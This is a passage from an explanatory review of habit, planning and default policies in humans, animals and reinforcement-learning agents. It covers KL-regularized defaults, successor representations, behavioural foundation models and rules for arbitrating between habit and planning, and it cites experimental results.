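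The remaining task tested time pressure. Two of the three pictures shared a correct key, and people had either two seconds or one second to respond. With the one-second limit, policy complexity fell by half a standard deviation and people earned less. They also pressed the shared key more often for the third picture, where it was not the best choice. Their errors on the other two pictures did not increase significantly, so the deadline did not simply make people careless.

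To examine memory load, Lai and Gershman reanalysed an earlier experiment in which 40 people had learned picture sets of different sizes. At every set size, people's mistakes were biased towards the key that was correct most often. The bias grew slightly, though not steadily, with the number of pictures. Because the original experiment was not designed to measure this bias, and the increase was small and uneven, the evidence on memory load is weaker than the evidence on deadlines.

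In *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces*, Liu and Gershman (2025) showed participants six pictures and gave them seven keys. Six of the keys each earned the full reward for one picture, while the seventh was a safe default that earned a small reward for any picture. Participants had 2, 1 or 0.5 seconds to respond. With shorter deadlines, they used simpler policies and fewer different keys, and they pressed the safe key more. Thirteen participants averaged no more than 0.15 points a trial, although pressing the safe key every time would have earned 0.2. The main results held when these participants were excluded.

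These findings fit the formula, but they do not show that people solve the optimisation problem behind it. Most participants in the three-task study earned less than the best policy of the same complexity would have. Lai and Gershman compared their model with rivals that learned about each picture separately, but a model that let learning about one picture spill over to the others might also favour the common key. The experiments did not change any rewards after training, so they show a bias towards common actions but do not establish a habit by the devaluation test. The bias differs from a repetition-based habit, which ties an action to one situation. P(a) averages over all situations, so it can push people towards a key even when they see a picture for which they have hardly ever pressed it.

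### A penalty for leaving the default

Reinforcement-learning researchers build the same trade-off into training by subtracting a penalty from the reward at each step:

r − λ KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here π₀ is the default policy and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the agent's action probabilities are from the default's. It is the average of log(π/π₀) over the actions the agent takes, and is zero when the two policies match. In the example with A and B, raising the chance of B from the default's 10 per cent to 23 per cent gives a divergence of 0.1 bits, while raising it to 86 per cent gives 2.3 bits.

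*Exploiting Hierarchy for Learning and Transfer in KL-regularized RL* (Tirumala, Noh and colleagues, 2019) gives the best policy for this objective. It has the same form as before, the default multiplied by an exponential of value, with b equal to 1/λ. The only difference is that Q now also includes the penalties the agent expects to incur later.

A designer can fix the default in advance. If the default gives every action the same probability, the penalty discourages the agent from becoming too predictable, which is a common way to encourage exploration. Alternatively, the designer can train the default alongside the policy to imitate the agent. But a default with a large enough network and access to all the agent's information can copy the agent exactly. The penalty then vanishes and the default has no effect.

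In *Information Asymmetry in KL-Regularized RL*, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019) withheld some information from the default policy. Their simulated four-legged robot had to reach a series of targets. The agent received the robot's joint positions and the target's location, but the default received only the joint positions. Without the target's location, the default could at best predict the average movement across all targets, which is walking. Between targets, the agent stayed close to this default. Near a target, where the robot had to stop and turn, the divergence between the agent's policy and the default rose sharply.

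The default sped up learning considerably when rewards were sparse and the body was complicated, as when a humanoid chased a moving target or the four-legged robot collected apples in a maze or pushed a box to a target. A default that received only information about the body usually worked best. The default made little or no difference when rewards guided the agent at every step or when the body was a simple rolling ball. Galashov and colleagues suggest that the agent already learned easily from the dense rewards, and that the ball's movements had little structure for a default to capture.

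They also tested transfer by reusing trained defaults on a harder task, in which the four-legged robot had to push a box to one of two targets and then go to the other. A default from an earlier task made learning significantly faster. A default from a simpler box-pushing task helped more than one from walking to targets, and it helped even more if it had received the box's position. Hiding everything except the robot's body from the default is therefore not always best. The default should also receive information that the agent should respond to in the same way in the old and new tasks.

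Even a default policy with no inputs can be useful. In a set of 30 tasks in first-person 3D environments, the agent had 648 possible actions at each step, most of them odd combinations of moving, turning and looking. A default that learned only how often to take each action moved forward about 70 per cent of the time and backward about 10 per cent. Agents with this default outperformed agents whose default gave all 648 actions equal probability. The advantage disappeared when the researchers switched to a small, hand-picked set of sensible actions.

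Many developers use the same penalty when they fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning. The default is a frozen copy of the model from before this training, and the penalty keeps the new model's outputs close to the copy's. The copy receives the same text as the model in training, but the penalty still has an effect because developers do not update the copy. The formula also implies that a response the starting model almost never gives needs a much higher reward than other responses to become common.

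### Letting training decide what the default ignores

Galashov and colleagues had to choose by hand what to hide. Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, describe an agent that learns this for itself. Their method, minimum description length control, borrows an idea from statistics: the best model of some data is the one that gives the shortest complete description, counting both the model and the exceptions to it. "Took the bus every day except 3 March" is shorter than a list of every journey. Here the data are the agent's own behaviour, the default policy is the rule, and departures from it are the exceptions. The agent maximises

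expected reward − λ × (departure from the default) − μ × (complexity of the default)

where μ is the weight on complexity.

Two recurrent neural networks of the same size receive the same inputs. The control network learns from reward but is penalised for departing from the default, and its output always determines the action. The default network learns to imitate the control network. Random noise disturbs the default network's connections, and the complexity term favours more noise. Because noise destroys information, the default network keeps a connection precise only if that improves its imitation enough. If μ, the weight on the complexity term, is very large, the default carries almost no information and the control network has to depart from it constantly, whereas if μ is zero, the default can become as complicated as the behaviour it copies.

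To test generalisation, Moskovitz and colleagues trained agents to reach marked cells in a grid of four rooms. For 40,000 episodes the goals lay on alternate cells, like the black squares of a chessboard. The goals then moved to the cells in between. Agents with the complexity term needed fewer trials to find a shortest path to the new goals than agents with the same two networks but no complexity term. In a separate test, a simulated walking body learned to run faster if it had first learned related tasks such as standing and walking.

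In another experiment, the agent received a cue to go to one corner of the grid in 90 per cent of episodes and to the opposite corner in the other 10 per cent. After training, it could reach either corner when cued. When the researchers removed the control network and let the default choose the actions, the agent headed for the common corner regardless of the cue. In the later version of this work, *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues, 2024), a filter on the inputs showed that the default network received the cue but had learned to ignore it. Because one goal was so much more common, the cue was less useful than other inputs for predicting the control network's behaviour. People with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex make a similar error, often going to a familiar place when asked to go somewhere new.

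The two networks also differed on a version of the two-step task that gave the agent a cue about which choice usually led to which state. With some settings, the control network showed the model-based pattern and the default showed the model-free pattern. Neither network contained a planner, and the control network learned through a standard model-free method. It produced the model-based pattern by making good use of the cue, which the default didn't do because that takes a more complex policy. In most of the settings the researchers tried, the two patterns were mixed, so this objective can produce a clean split but doesn't always.

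### What overtraining does to the default

Moskovitz and colleagues also simulated a rat overtrained to press a lever. Pressing gave a reward of 1 with 50% probability, and doing something else always gave 0.1. After 100 to 2,000 trials, the researchers stopped rewarding presses. They ran 750 more trials and measured how often the agent still pressed at the end. The longer the original training, the more it pressed. Removing the default policy weakened this effect.

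Early in training, the control network has learned to press but the default has not, so the agent can stop pressing with little penalty. After long training the default also presses, and any departure from it incurs a larger penalty. In the simulation, pressing is now worse by 0.1 and λ is 0.1, so b is 10 and the exponent in the formula is 10 × 0.1 = 1, the same as in the b = 1 row of the table. If the default still presses 90 per cent of the time, the best policy under the penalty is to do something else on only 23 per cent of trials, so the agent usually keeps pressing even if its estimate of the new rewards is perfectly accurate.

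This state does not last, because the default keeps imitating the agent. If the default fully matched the agent's policy before each further change in that policy, the odds of leaving the lever would rise by a factor of 2.7 per round, and in the third round the agent would no longer press the lever most of the time. Each round takes longer if the default learns slowly.

The simulation reproduces slow relearning, but it is not a devaluation test, because the researchers measured pressing only after 750 trials of new experience. They accept that the result fits poorly with a theory about faster adaptation, but reply that generalisation "can cut both ways" because a bias that helps across most tasks will hurt in some.

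### One intention for habit and goal

Minimum description length control uses separate networks for habit and deliberate control. In *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, Han, Doya and colleagues (2024) let the two share most of their components. Their agent has an "intention", a list of four numbers that a single policy network turns into movement. The agent computes two versions of the intention, each with a mean and a degree of uncertainty. The habitual version is a Bayesian prior, an estimate based only on what the agent has seen, before it takes the goal into account. The goal-directed version is the corresponding posterior. To find it, the agent searches for an intention that would lead it to see an image of the goal, according to its learned model, and that stays close to the habitual intention, again measured by KL divergence.

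The agent acts on an average of its habitual and goal-directed intentions, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance. If the habitual intention has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the goal-directed one has a standard deviation of 1, their precisions are 4 and 1, so habit gets 80 per cent of the weight. The agent can also stop searching once the combined intention is precise enough, so a well-practised agent spends less time planning.

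Han and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated T-shaped maze, which it saw through a low-resolution camera. At first the left exit gave more reward than the right. As the agent practised, its habitual intention became more precise and gained more control over its actions. The researchers then devalued the left exit and replaced the goal image with a view from the right exit. In the first two trials after the change, agents with 40,000 or 80,000 steps of training clearly shifted towards the right, while those with 160,000 or 320,000 steps shifted less. Because the agents had the new goal and little chance to relearn, this experiment is much closer to the devaluation test than the lever simulation was.

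Longer training also slowed the later recovery, partly because the goal-directed system took longer to adjust. The most heavily trained agents relied more on this system during recovery because their habitual intention became more uncertain. Han and colleagues suspect that the KL term is partly responsible for the slow adjustment, since it ties the goal-directed intention to the old habit.

The same tie helped the agents reach goals they had never trained for. In another experiment, both exits gave equal rewards, so the agents learned to use either. The researchers then froze the networks and gave the agents new goals, such as reaching a spot in the middle of the maze or seeing more red. The agents usually succeeded because they could search among movements that already worked instead of all possible ones. They may fail if a goal requires something outside their habits. Han and colleagues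 give the example of a player who has to lose to a weaker opponent on purpose. These results come from one small maze, so it is unclear how well such a search would work for an agent with many more movements.

### When a default speeds learning and when it slows revision

A default saves the most time when the agent has to explore. If the agent that moves forward 70 per cent of the time followed its default independently at each step, it would move forward ten times in a row in about 3 per cent of attempts (0.7¹⁰). An agent that picked forward, backward or neither with equal probability would do so about once in 59,000 attempts. When rewards are sparse, this difference can determine whether the agent ever finds a reward to learn from. But if the agent had to back out of a narrow passage in ten steps, it would succeed about once in ten billion attempts with the learned default, compared with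 once in 59,000 with equal probabilities.

Limited exploration is also a larger obstacle to revising a choice than the penalty for departing from the default. An agent that knows the values of both actions will prefer the new one once its advantage exceeds λ × ln(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that the default gives to the old and new actions. This threshold only about triples, from 2.2λ to 6.9λ, when the default goes from 90 to 10 to 999 to 1. The wait to discover that the new action has improved grows about a hundredfold, because an agent that follows its default tries that action about once in ten choices in the first case and once in a thousand in the second. Telling the agent about the change, as Han and colleagues did with a new goal image, removes this wait but not the penalty.

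How well a default keeps working also depends on what changes. The walking default of Galashov and colleagues never receives the target's location, so it still works when the target changes. If a leg were injured, the default's way of moving would no longer work, and the penalty would discourage the agent from finding another. The default in the two-corner grid, by contrast, stores a destination, so it hinders the agent once the rare corner becomes the common one. A designer who knows which conditions are likely to change can keep the default from storing a response to them, and can lower λ when they change.

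## Can an agent respond to new rewards without planning?

A default policy that stores no destination still works when the goal moves, but the agent needs another way to find out where to go. A planner works this out by following its model step by step. If an agent has stored where its behaviour leads separately from the reward at each place, it can instead work this out with a single multiplication.

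### Where the agent expects to go

The successor representation, M, is a table of predictions about future visits. The entry M(s, j) is the number of times the agent expects to be in state j after starting in state s, with later visits discounted:

M(s, j) = E[1(s₀ = j) + γ1(s₁ = j) + γ²1(s₂ = j) + …]

Each term 1(·) equals 1 if the agent is in state j at that step and 0 otherwise. In the S1 and S2 example, an agent that starts in S1 reaches S3 after one step and S5 after two. The row for S1 therefore contains 1 for S1 itself, 0.9 for S3, 0.81 for S5 and zero for the rest. To find the value of a state, the agent multiplies each entry in its row by the reward in that state, R(j), and adds up the results:

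V(s) = Σ M(s, j) R(j), or V = MR for all states at once

For S1 this gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the same value that the temporal-difference learner reached.

The agent can learn M by temporal differences too, as Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) explain in *Predictive representations*. After each move from s to s′, it updates the whole row for s:

M(s, j) ← M(s, j) + η[1(s = j) + γM(s′, j) − M(s, j)]

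This is the usual rule for learning values, except that a visit to j replaces the reward. Because the rule doesn't use reward, an agent can learn M in a maze without food. Tolman's rats also seem to have learned something about their maze when it had no food.

When the reward at S5 falls to 1, the agent changes one entry in R. This immediately lowers the value of S1 to 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. S2 is worth 3.24, so the agent goes there on its first choice, without having revisited S1 or simulated the route from it.

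Now suppose the rewards stay the same but S3 and S4 swap destinations, and the agent learns this only from rounds that start at S3 or S4. It corrects the rows for those two states, so it values S3 at 0.9 × 4 = 3.6. But the row for S1 still predicts a visit to S5, so the agent still values S1 at 8.1, which is inconsistent with its new value for S3. S1 leads only to S3, so it should be worth 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24, which is the value a planner computes.

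*Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms* describes two remedies. The agent can recompute M at the moment of choice, or update it between choices by replaying remembered steps. With a learning rate of 0.1, it would have to replay the moves from S1 to S3 and from S2 to S4 seven times each before it preferred S2, but it would need no new experience.

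The agent's habits can also lead it to the wrong choice, because M predicts visits under the policy the agent followed while learning. Suppose S4 has a second exit, to a state S7 with no reward, and the agent has learned never to take it. If the reward at S7 rises to 20, S2 becomes worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The agent can record the new reward, but M still predicts zero visits to S7, so the agent multiplies 20 by zero and keeps choosing S1.

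How an agent explores before any reward appears therefore affects how quickly it later learns to find one. In the simulations of *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, agents explored a maze for 50 unrewarded trials and then learned to find a reward in it. They learned faster if the unrewarded trials had ended at the future reward site than if they had explored at random or ended each trial somewhere else. Rats showed a similar pattern in comparable experiments.

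### People adapt better to new rewards than to new routes

*The successor representation in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people rely on M, using the picture sequences described earlier, in which either the final rewards or the third pictures swapped. Fifty-eight people played twenty games each. The researchers measured how far each person's preference shifted towards the opening picture that had become the better one. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reports average shifts of 0.52 after a reward change and 0.45 after a transition change. In control games, where the better option stayed the same, the average shift was close to zero.

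The gap is small but statistically reliable, and it is hard to explain with stored values and planning alone, since any mixture of the two should score equally in both conditions. A pure successor learner would have scored zero after transition changes. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the successor representation with planning. In the simplest such mixture, both parts respond equally to new rewards, but only planning responds to new transitions. Under that assumption, the ratio of the scores gives planning about 87 per cent of the weight. People also answered more slowly after transition changes, when they would have needed to plan. In a second experiment, people chose their way through the rooms of a castle and again adapted better to new rewards than to new transitions.

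Other mechanisms can produce the same ordering. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* reproduces it with a network that has no successor representation. The network stores each picture with a running record of the pictures before it, and later recalls the memories that best match the current situation.

In *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026) ran a harder version with 520 people who drink alcohol, half of them at high-risk levels. Participants searched for drinks in a virtual bar or for cash in a virtual apartment, and learned which of four paths through ten states gave the most reward. They then started from later states and discovered a change there. Finally, they chose from the beginning again, without feedback. In one condition, a large reward appeared in a state they had previously had little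 reason to visit, like S7 in the example.

The 130 low-risk drinkers in the apartment adapted to new rewards, including the one in the neglected place. After a change in transitions, they switched paths no more often than in the control condition. An ordinary successor representation explains why they failed to adapt to the new transitions, but not why they adapted to the reward in the neglected place. The researchers found no sign that people had visited that place often during training.

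Musial and colleagues suggest that people had built M as if they chose at random, perhaps during the first four trials, which took everyone down each path once. In the S7 example, an agent that expected to take each exit from S4 half the time would value S2 at 0.405 × 4 + 0.405 × 20 = 9.72 after the change. That is well below the true value of 16.2 but above the 8.1 for S1, so the agent would switch to S2.

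The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the data, and they could not rule out a planner that learns rewards faster than transitions. A version of the random-policy account that keeps predictions only for a few rewarded places fitted slightly better than that planner (141 against 148 on a measure where lower is better, with standard errors of about 6). Response times are also evidence against the planner. People took 529 milliseconds after a transition change and 576 after a reward change, so they did not seem to do extra computation when the transitions changed. In the picture task, they did slow down, and they partly adapted. People may adapt to changed routes only when they take the time to plan.

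High-risk drinkers were no more likely than low-risk drinkers to use the successor-like strategy. In the bar, both groups seemed to use it less and to depend more on stored values.

*Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior* (2025) found that people learn such predictions alongside shorter-range ones, mostly through eligibility traces. These are fading records of recent states that let one new observation update the predictions for several earlier states at once. Traces speed up learning along a route, but they would not help in the S1 example, because an agent that starts at S3 has no trace of S1.

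### A separate value for each kind of reward

Adapting to hunger or thirst requires even less than a successor representation. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that an animal learns a separate value Vᵢ for each kind of reward, such as food or water, by ordinary temporal-difference learning. When it chooses, it weights each value by its current need, mᵢ:

V(s) = Σ mᵢVᵢ(s)

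If S5 delivers food and S6 delivers water, the agent stores a food value of 8.1 for S1 and a water value of 3.24 for S2. While it is equally hungry and thirsty, with both weights at 1, it chooses S1. After a large meal the weight on food might fall to 0.1. S1 is then worth 0.81 and the agent goes to S2 immediately.

Millidge and colleagues apply the idea to rats that had learned that one lever signalled sugary juice and another signalled very salty water, which they disliked. The experimenters then put the rats into a state that mimics a lack of salt, which they had never experienced. The rats immediately approached the salt lever. An agent with a single stored value for each lever would have avoided the salt lever until it had tasted the salt again. An agent that stores a separate value for salt only needs to change the sign of the weight on that value.

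The scheme predicts that some dopamine neurons respond more to one kind of reward than to another. In recordings from a monkey that received juice or banana, some neurons responded more to signals for food and others more to signals for juice. These data cover only 19 neurons in one animal.

Separate values take up little memory. With 100 states and three kinds of reward, an agent stores 300 values, whereas a full successor representation has 10,000 entries. But without relearning, the agent can only respond to a change in how much weight it gives a kind of reward. If the food moves from S5 to S6, the food value of S1 stays at 8.1 until the agent relearns it.

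The devaluation test is hard to interpret because a rat that stops pressing a lever after eating its fill may have used a model of what the lever does, or it may have reduced the weight on a stored food value. When two levers deliver different foods and only one food loses its appeal, the second explanation requires a separate stored value for each food.

### Successor features and stored policies

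A table of visits from every state to every other is impractical for a robot with a camera, which never receives exactly the same image twice. Successor features replace the states with a short list of numbers φ that describe what happens at each step. The designer or a learning algorithm chooses φ so that reward is a weighted sum, r = φ · w. The agent learns ψ(s, a), the discounted total of each feature that it expects after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. The value of the action is

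Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

When the reward changes, only w changes.

Suppose a delivery robot has two features, parcels delivered and energy used, and has stored two policies, one fast and one energy-saving. From its current state, the best action under the fast policy leads to 10 parcels and 8 units of energy, and the best action under the energy-saving policy leads to 6 parcels and 2 units. If the reward is 1 per parcel with a penalty of 0.1 per unit of energy, these actions are worth 9.2 and 5.8, respectively. If the penalty rises to 1 per unit, the values become 2 and 4, and the robot immediately takes the energy-saving action.

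This method of choosing is called generalised policy improvement. In every state, the agent computes the value of each action under each stored policy, keeps the highest value for each action, and takes the action with the highest result:

π(s) = argmaxₐ maxᵢ ψᵢ(s, a) · w

The robot can follow the fast policy at one junction and the thrifty one at the next. If its successor features are exact, it will do at least as well as it would by following the best single stored policy. It may still do badly if none of those policies suits the new reward. With universal successor features, one trained network takes w as an input and produces the policy for it, so the robot doesn't need to search through stored policies.

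### Turning a new reward into a policy

Forward-backward representations learn the features and the predictions of future visits together. One network, F(s, a, z), summarises where the agent will go if it takes action a in state s and then follows the policy labelled by z, a list of numbers. Another network, B(s⁺), summarises the state s⁺ as a destination. Training adjusts both networks to make F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) match how often the agent will visit s⁺, relative to how common that state is in the training data.

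To find the value of an action, the agent would average F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) × r(s⁺) over the states in the data. F does not depend on s⁺, so it comes outside the average:

Q(s, a) = F(s, a, z) · z, where z = average of r(s)B(s)

The agent can therefore compress a reward function into a short list of numbers, z, by averaging reward times B over sampled states. Suppose four sampled states have B vectors of (1, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 1), with rewards of 0, 2, 4 and 4. Then z is (0.5, 2), which is closer in direction to the B vectors of the second pair of states. The agent can also use z to select its policy, because it learned during training to take the action with the highest F · z for many randomly drawn values of z.

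Researchers call this ability to handle a new reward "zero-shot". Di Ventura, Kleuker and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, define it as producing a good policy for a new reward without further training, planning or substantial computation. They admit that the limit on computation is vague. They regard computing z, which takes the same time however many behaviours the network has learned, as clearly zero-shot. Searching through stored policies takes longer as their number grows, and they consider it a grey area.

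An agent that responds to new rewards without planning still needs information about the task. It normally receives a set of states labelled with their rewards, and it may need many of them. In *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, Bagot, Lefort and Matignon (2026) point out that nobody can prepare such a set when the reward comes from a user's reactions or a changing electricity price. Their agent learns about the reward by acting. At each step it picks a z that it expects to bring a high reward or lead it to features it knows little about, and then updates its estimate. So far they have tested this only in a 9 × 9 grid.

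These agents can act without planning because they do most of the computation beforehand, by training on many possible rewards that they may never be given.

### How well do these agents perform?

Networks that learn many behaviours in this way are called behavioural foundation models. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) compared five of these models on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and manipulation tasks. The agents trained without rewards and then received a reward function for each task. The standard procedure finds z by least squares, which minimises the average squared difference between the true rewards and the reconstructed ones. Their method starts from that z and adjusts it so that the most rewarding states stand out more clearly from the rest. The adjustment takes less than a second and leaves the networks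 unchanged.

The table gives success rates in per cent for the forward-backward representation and for TD-JEPA, a newer method that also trains features and predictions together. The averages cover all nine tasks.

| Task | Forward-backward, standard | Forward-backward, adjusted | TD-JEPA, standard | TD-JEPA, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot in a medium maze | 77.5 | 88.8 | 63.1 | 83.2 |
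| Large maze, trained on short trajectories | 51.5 | 45.7 | 39.2 | 45.1 |
| Moving one cube | 50.4 | 54.0 | 20.3 | 55.9 |
| Moving two cubes | 1.9 | 3.1 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Button puzzle | 5.7 | 9.6 | 11.2 | 14.1 |
| Average | 40.8 | 44.8 | 32.6 | 45.3 |

The agents do well in mazes of moderate size but almost always fail at moving two cubes. The unfamiliar rewards do not fully explain the low averages. With another representation, an agent trained directly to reach goals succeeded in only 37.7 per cent of attempts, compared with 31.1 per cent for the standard zero-shot procedure and 39.1 per cent for the adjusted one.

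Tu and colleagues also tested two methods from 2025 meant to improve z through practice on the new task. After 20 episodes, these methods averaged 20.8 and 27.7 per cent across the five representations. Without any practice, the standard procedure reached 28.7 per cent and the adjusted one 35.1, so a little practice can evidently make the choice of policy worse.

The adjustment also improved performance on 42 of 45 simulated humanoid tasks that give some reward at nearly every step, although the gains were generally smaller than on OGBench.

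### What the stored predictions leave out

An agent cannot represent a reward that depends on a difference its features don't capture. Suppose the reward is 1 at a goal and 0 at its four neighbours, but all five states have the same features. A least-squares fit gives each of them a reward of 0.2, so the agent has no reason to prefer the goal to the squares around it. Forward-backward representations do not need features chosen in advance, and with large enough networks they could in theory handle any reward. In practice, F and B are short lists of numbers that only approximate the agent's future visits, and this approximation introduces other errors. When Di Ventura and colleagues compared methods in a grid of 104 states, the methods had similar total errors, but from different sources.

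Even with suitable features, the agent can misjudge the task. Least squares counts every sampled state equally, so thousands of uninformative states can outweigh the few informative ones. Adding features does not necessarily help. When Tu and colleagues increased the number of features in one maze from 50 to 500 without providing more reward samples, success with the standard procedure fell from 74.3 to 9.2 per cent, while the adjusted procedure still reached 79.6 per cent. The agent had evidently learned policies that could solve the task, but the standard procedure usually picked the wrong one.

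Training data also limit these agents. If the data contain few examples of a robot running backwards, its predictions about running backwards are mostly guesswork, and a new reward may select a policy whose high estimated value rests on those guesses. Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning*, try to prevent this by estimating how often a policy would visit each state compared with how often that state appears in the data, and searching for a z whose policy stays in states with enough examples. They report gains on all their benchmarks. In the comparison by Tu and colleagues, however, the method averaged 40.2 per cent with the forward-backward representation, about the same as the standard method's 40.8. It raised success from 7.6 to 33.5 per cent in a task with several household objects but lowered it from 69.9 to 51.9 per cent in one of the mazes.

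All these methods assume that actions keep having the same effects, so they share the weakness of M when S3 and S4 swap destinations. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) shows this in a grid of coloured cells with a changeable layout. Behavioural foundation models adapted to new rewards within six episodes when the layout was fixed, but failed when trained on several layouts. Unable to tell which layout it was in, the agent learned an average policy that suited none of them.

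The same researchers trained a simulated humanoid to imitate recorded human movements while they varied wind and gravity. A controller trained without these variations had an average joint-position error of 117 under familiar conditions and 195 under unfamiliar ones. Training across many conditions reduced the error under unfamiliar conditions to 152 but raised it under familiar ones to 133. Adding a network that estimates the current conditions from the humanoid's recent movements and passes the estimate to the controller reduced the errors to 122 under familiar conditions and 146 under unfamiliar ones. With this estimate, the controller can adjust to a change in wind without planning, but only after the humanoid has moved enough for the network to detect the change. It still does worse in conditions unlike those it trained on.

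## How should an agent decide when to plan?

Unlike stored predictions of future visits, a planner with an up-to-date model can handle new routes as well as new rewards. Planning takes time, however, and an agent that planned before every choice would spend that time even when its habit was right. An agent with both a habit-like controller and a planning controller therefore needs arbitration, a process that sets how much each one determines the action. Researchers have proposed four main rules, based on the uncertainty of each controller's estimates, the value of the agent's time, the size of recent prediction errors, and the rewards each controller obtains.

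### Trusting the less uncertain estimate

In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed that each controller keeps a probability distribution over each action's value, and that the agent uses the estimate with the smaller variance. This variance reflects a lack of evidence, not the variability of the reward. Once the agent has established that a lever delivers a reward half the time, it has no remaining uncertainty about the lever's value.

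Early in training, the planner's estimates have lower variance than the stored values. When the agent finds food in the tray, the planner's values change immediately for every action that leads there, whereas stored values update backward one step at a time. Stored values catch up with practice, but the planner's estimates keep some error because a real search has to skip some branches. Daw and colleagues modeled this by adding error for every step of search.

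In simulations by Daw and colleagues, a rat pressed a lever and then entered a food tray. After long training, stored values controlled the lever press, but the planner still controlled entering the tray, which is one step closer to the food. When two actions earned two different foods, the planner kept control of both steps, because the same amount of experience was spread over more actions, and stored values use experience less efficiently than planning does. Real rats show all of these patterns in devaluation tests. The evidence about the tray is weak, though, because in the experiment they used, the effect was significant only when the analysis pooled the control rats with two groups of rats with brain lesions.

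This rule saves no time, because the agent can't compare the two controllers' estimates until both are finished. A well-practised agent should therefore respond no faster than a beginner.

### Planning when it is worth the time

Practice does seem to shorten deliberation. Rats in a maze often pause at a junction and look back and forth between the arms, and they do this less after long training. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, therefore included the cost of time in their rule. The agent plans to find the value of an action only if

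value of perfect information > R̄ × τ

As in the rule for chunking, R̄ is the average reward per unit of time. Here τ is the time that planning takes. The value of perfect information is the agent's expected gain from learning the action's exact value. This knowledge helps only if it changes the choice, either because the favourite turns out worse than the runner-up or because another action turns out better than the favourite.

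In the S1 and S2 example, an agent that finds out that the reward at S5 has fallen to 1 gains 2.43 by switching to S2. Suppose planning takes half a second and the agent normally earns 2 per second, so it gives up 1 by planning. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the reward has fallen, the expected gain from planning is 0.2 × 2.43 = 0.49, and the agent should act from habit. At 50 per cent the expected gain is 1.22, and it should plan. The break-even point is 41 per cent, or 21 per cent for an agent that normally earns only 1 per second.

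Keramati and colleagues calculate these probabilities from the spread of the habit's stored values, so the agent can decide whether to plan without planning. They simulated the lever task with 40 or 240 training trials. Planning time fell to zero after about 100 trials. When the food lost its value after 40 trials, the agent was still planning and immediately stopped preferring the lever. When the food lost its value after 240 trials, the agent kept pressing at first. Unrewarded presses then lowered the average reward, so the agent gave up less reward by spending time planning. They also brought the stored values of the two options closer together, which made planning more useful. Eventually the agent began to plan again.

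The model also explains why people respond more slowly when they have more options, and why practice removes the difference. But it predicts that the delay grows in proportion to the number of options, when in people it grows only with the logarithm of that number.

The uncertainty rule and the time-cost rule make different predictions about some choices after long training:

| Choice | Uncertainty rule | Time-cost rule |
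|---|---|---|
| One action, one outcome | Habit | Habit |
| Two actions, different outcomes of equal value | Planning | Planning |
| Two actions, the same outcome | Either, depending on the settings | Planning |
| Two actions, different outcomes of clearly different value | Planning | Habit |

Experiments on rats support the first two rows, where the rules agree. In 2011, Keramati and colleagues knew of no test of the other two rows. Under their rule, an agent with two equally good options can always gain from more exact values, but an agent with one clearly better option can choose it without them. The uncertainty rule depends only on how good the evidence is, regardless of the difference in value between the options. Experimenters could distinguish the rules by training rats on two levers at once, with equally attractive foods for one group and unequal foods for another, and then devaluing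 the better food.

### Weighting controllers by recent errors

An agent can also judge each controller by its recent prediction errors. Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014) argue in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* that people do this. The habit-like controller's error is the usual reward prediction error, while the planner's error measures how unexpected the next state was. If the planner's model gave S5 a 90 per cent chance of following S3, the error is 0.1 when S5 follows and 0.9 when another state does. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* applies the same scheme to people learning to avoid pain.

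The arbitrator combines the two controllers' values, giving more weight to the controller with the smaller recent errors. Kool, Cushman and Gershman, in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems*, note that the rule also includes a bias towards habit, to allow for the effort of planning. In the S1 and S2 example, after the reward has fallen, the planner values S1 at 0.81, while the habit controller's stored value is 8.1. Both controllers value S2 at 3.24. The agent switches to S2 only if the planner has more than two thirds of the weight, so if the arbitrator only slightly favours the planner, the agent still chooses S1.

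Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, scanned people's brains during a task that set the two controllers against each other. As in the earlier study by Lee and colleagues, activity in the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex, on both sides of the brain, followed the reliability of both controllers. Kim and colleagues found that it most closely followed the reliability of whichever controller was more reliable at the time. These correlations suggest that the brain tracks the quantities the rule requires, but not that this region uses them to assign control. Kool and colleagues describe an experiment in which disrupting the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex with magnetic stimulation made people rely more on habit in the two-step task. However, the stimulation may have impaired planning itself rather than the decision to plan.

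### Comparing what each controller earns

Higher stakes do not make either controller's predictions more accurate, so an agent that follows the uncertainty or reliability rule has no reason to plan more when the stakes rise. Kool and colleagues argue that people compare how much reward each controller earns in the current task, minus a penalty for the effort of planning. Planning seems to take considerable effort. When people had to keep two numbers in mind during the two-step task, planning had almost no influence on their choices.

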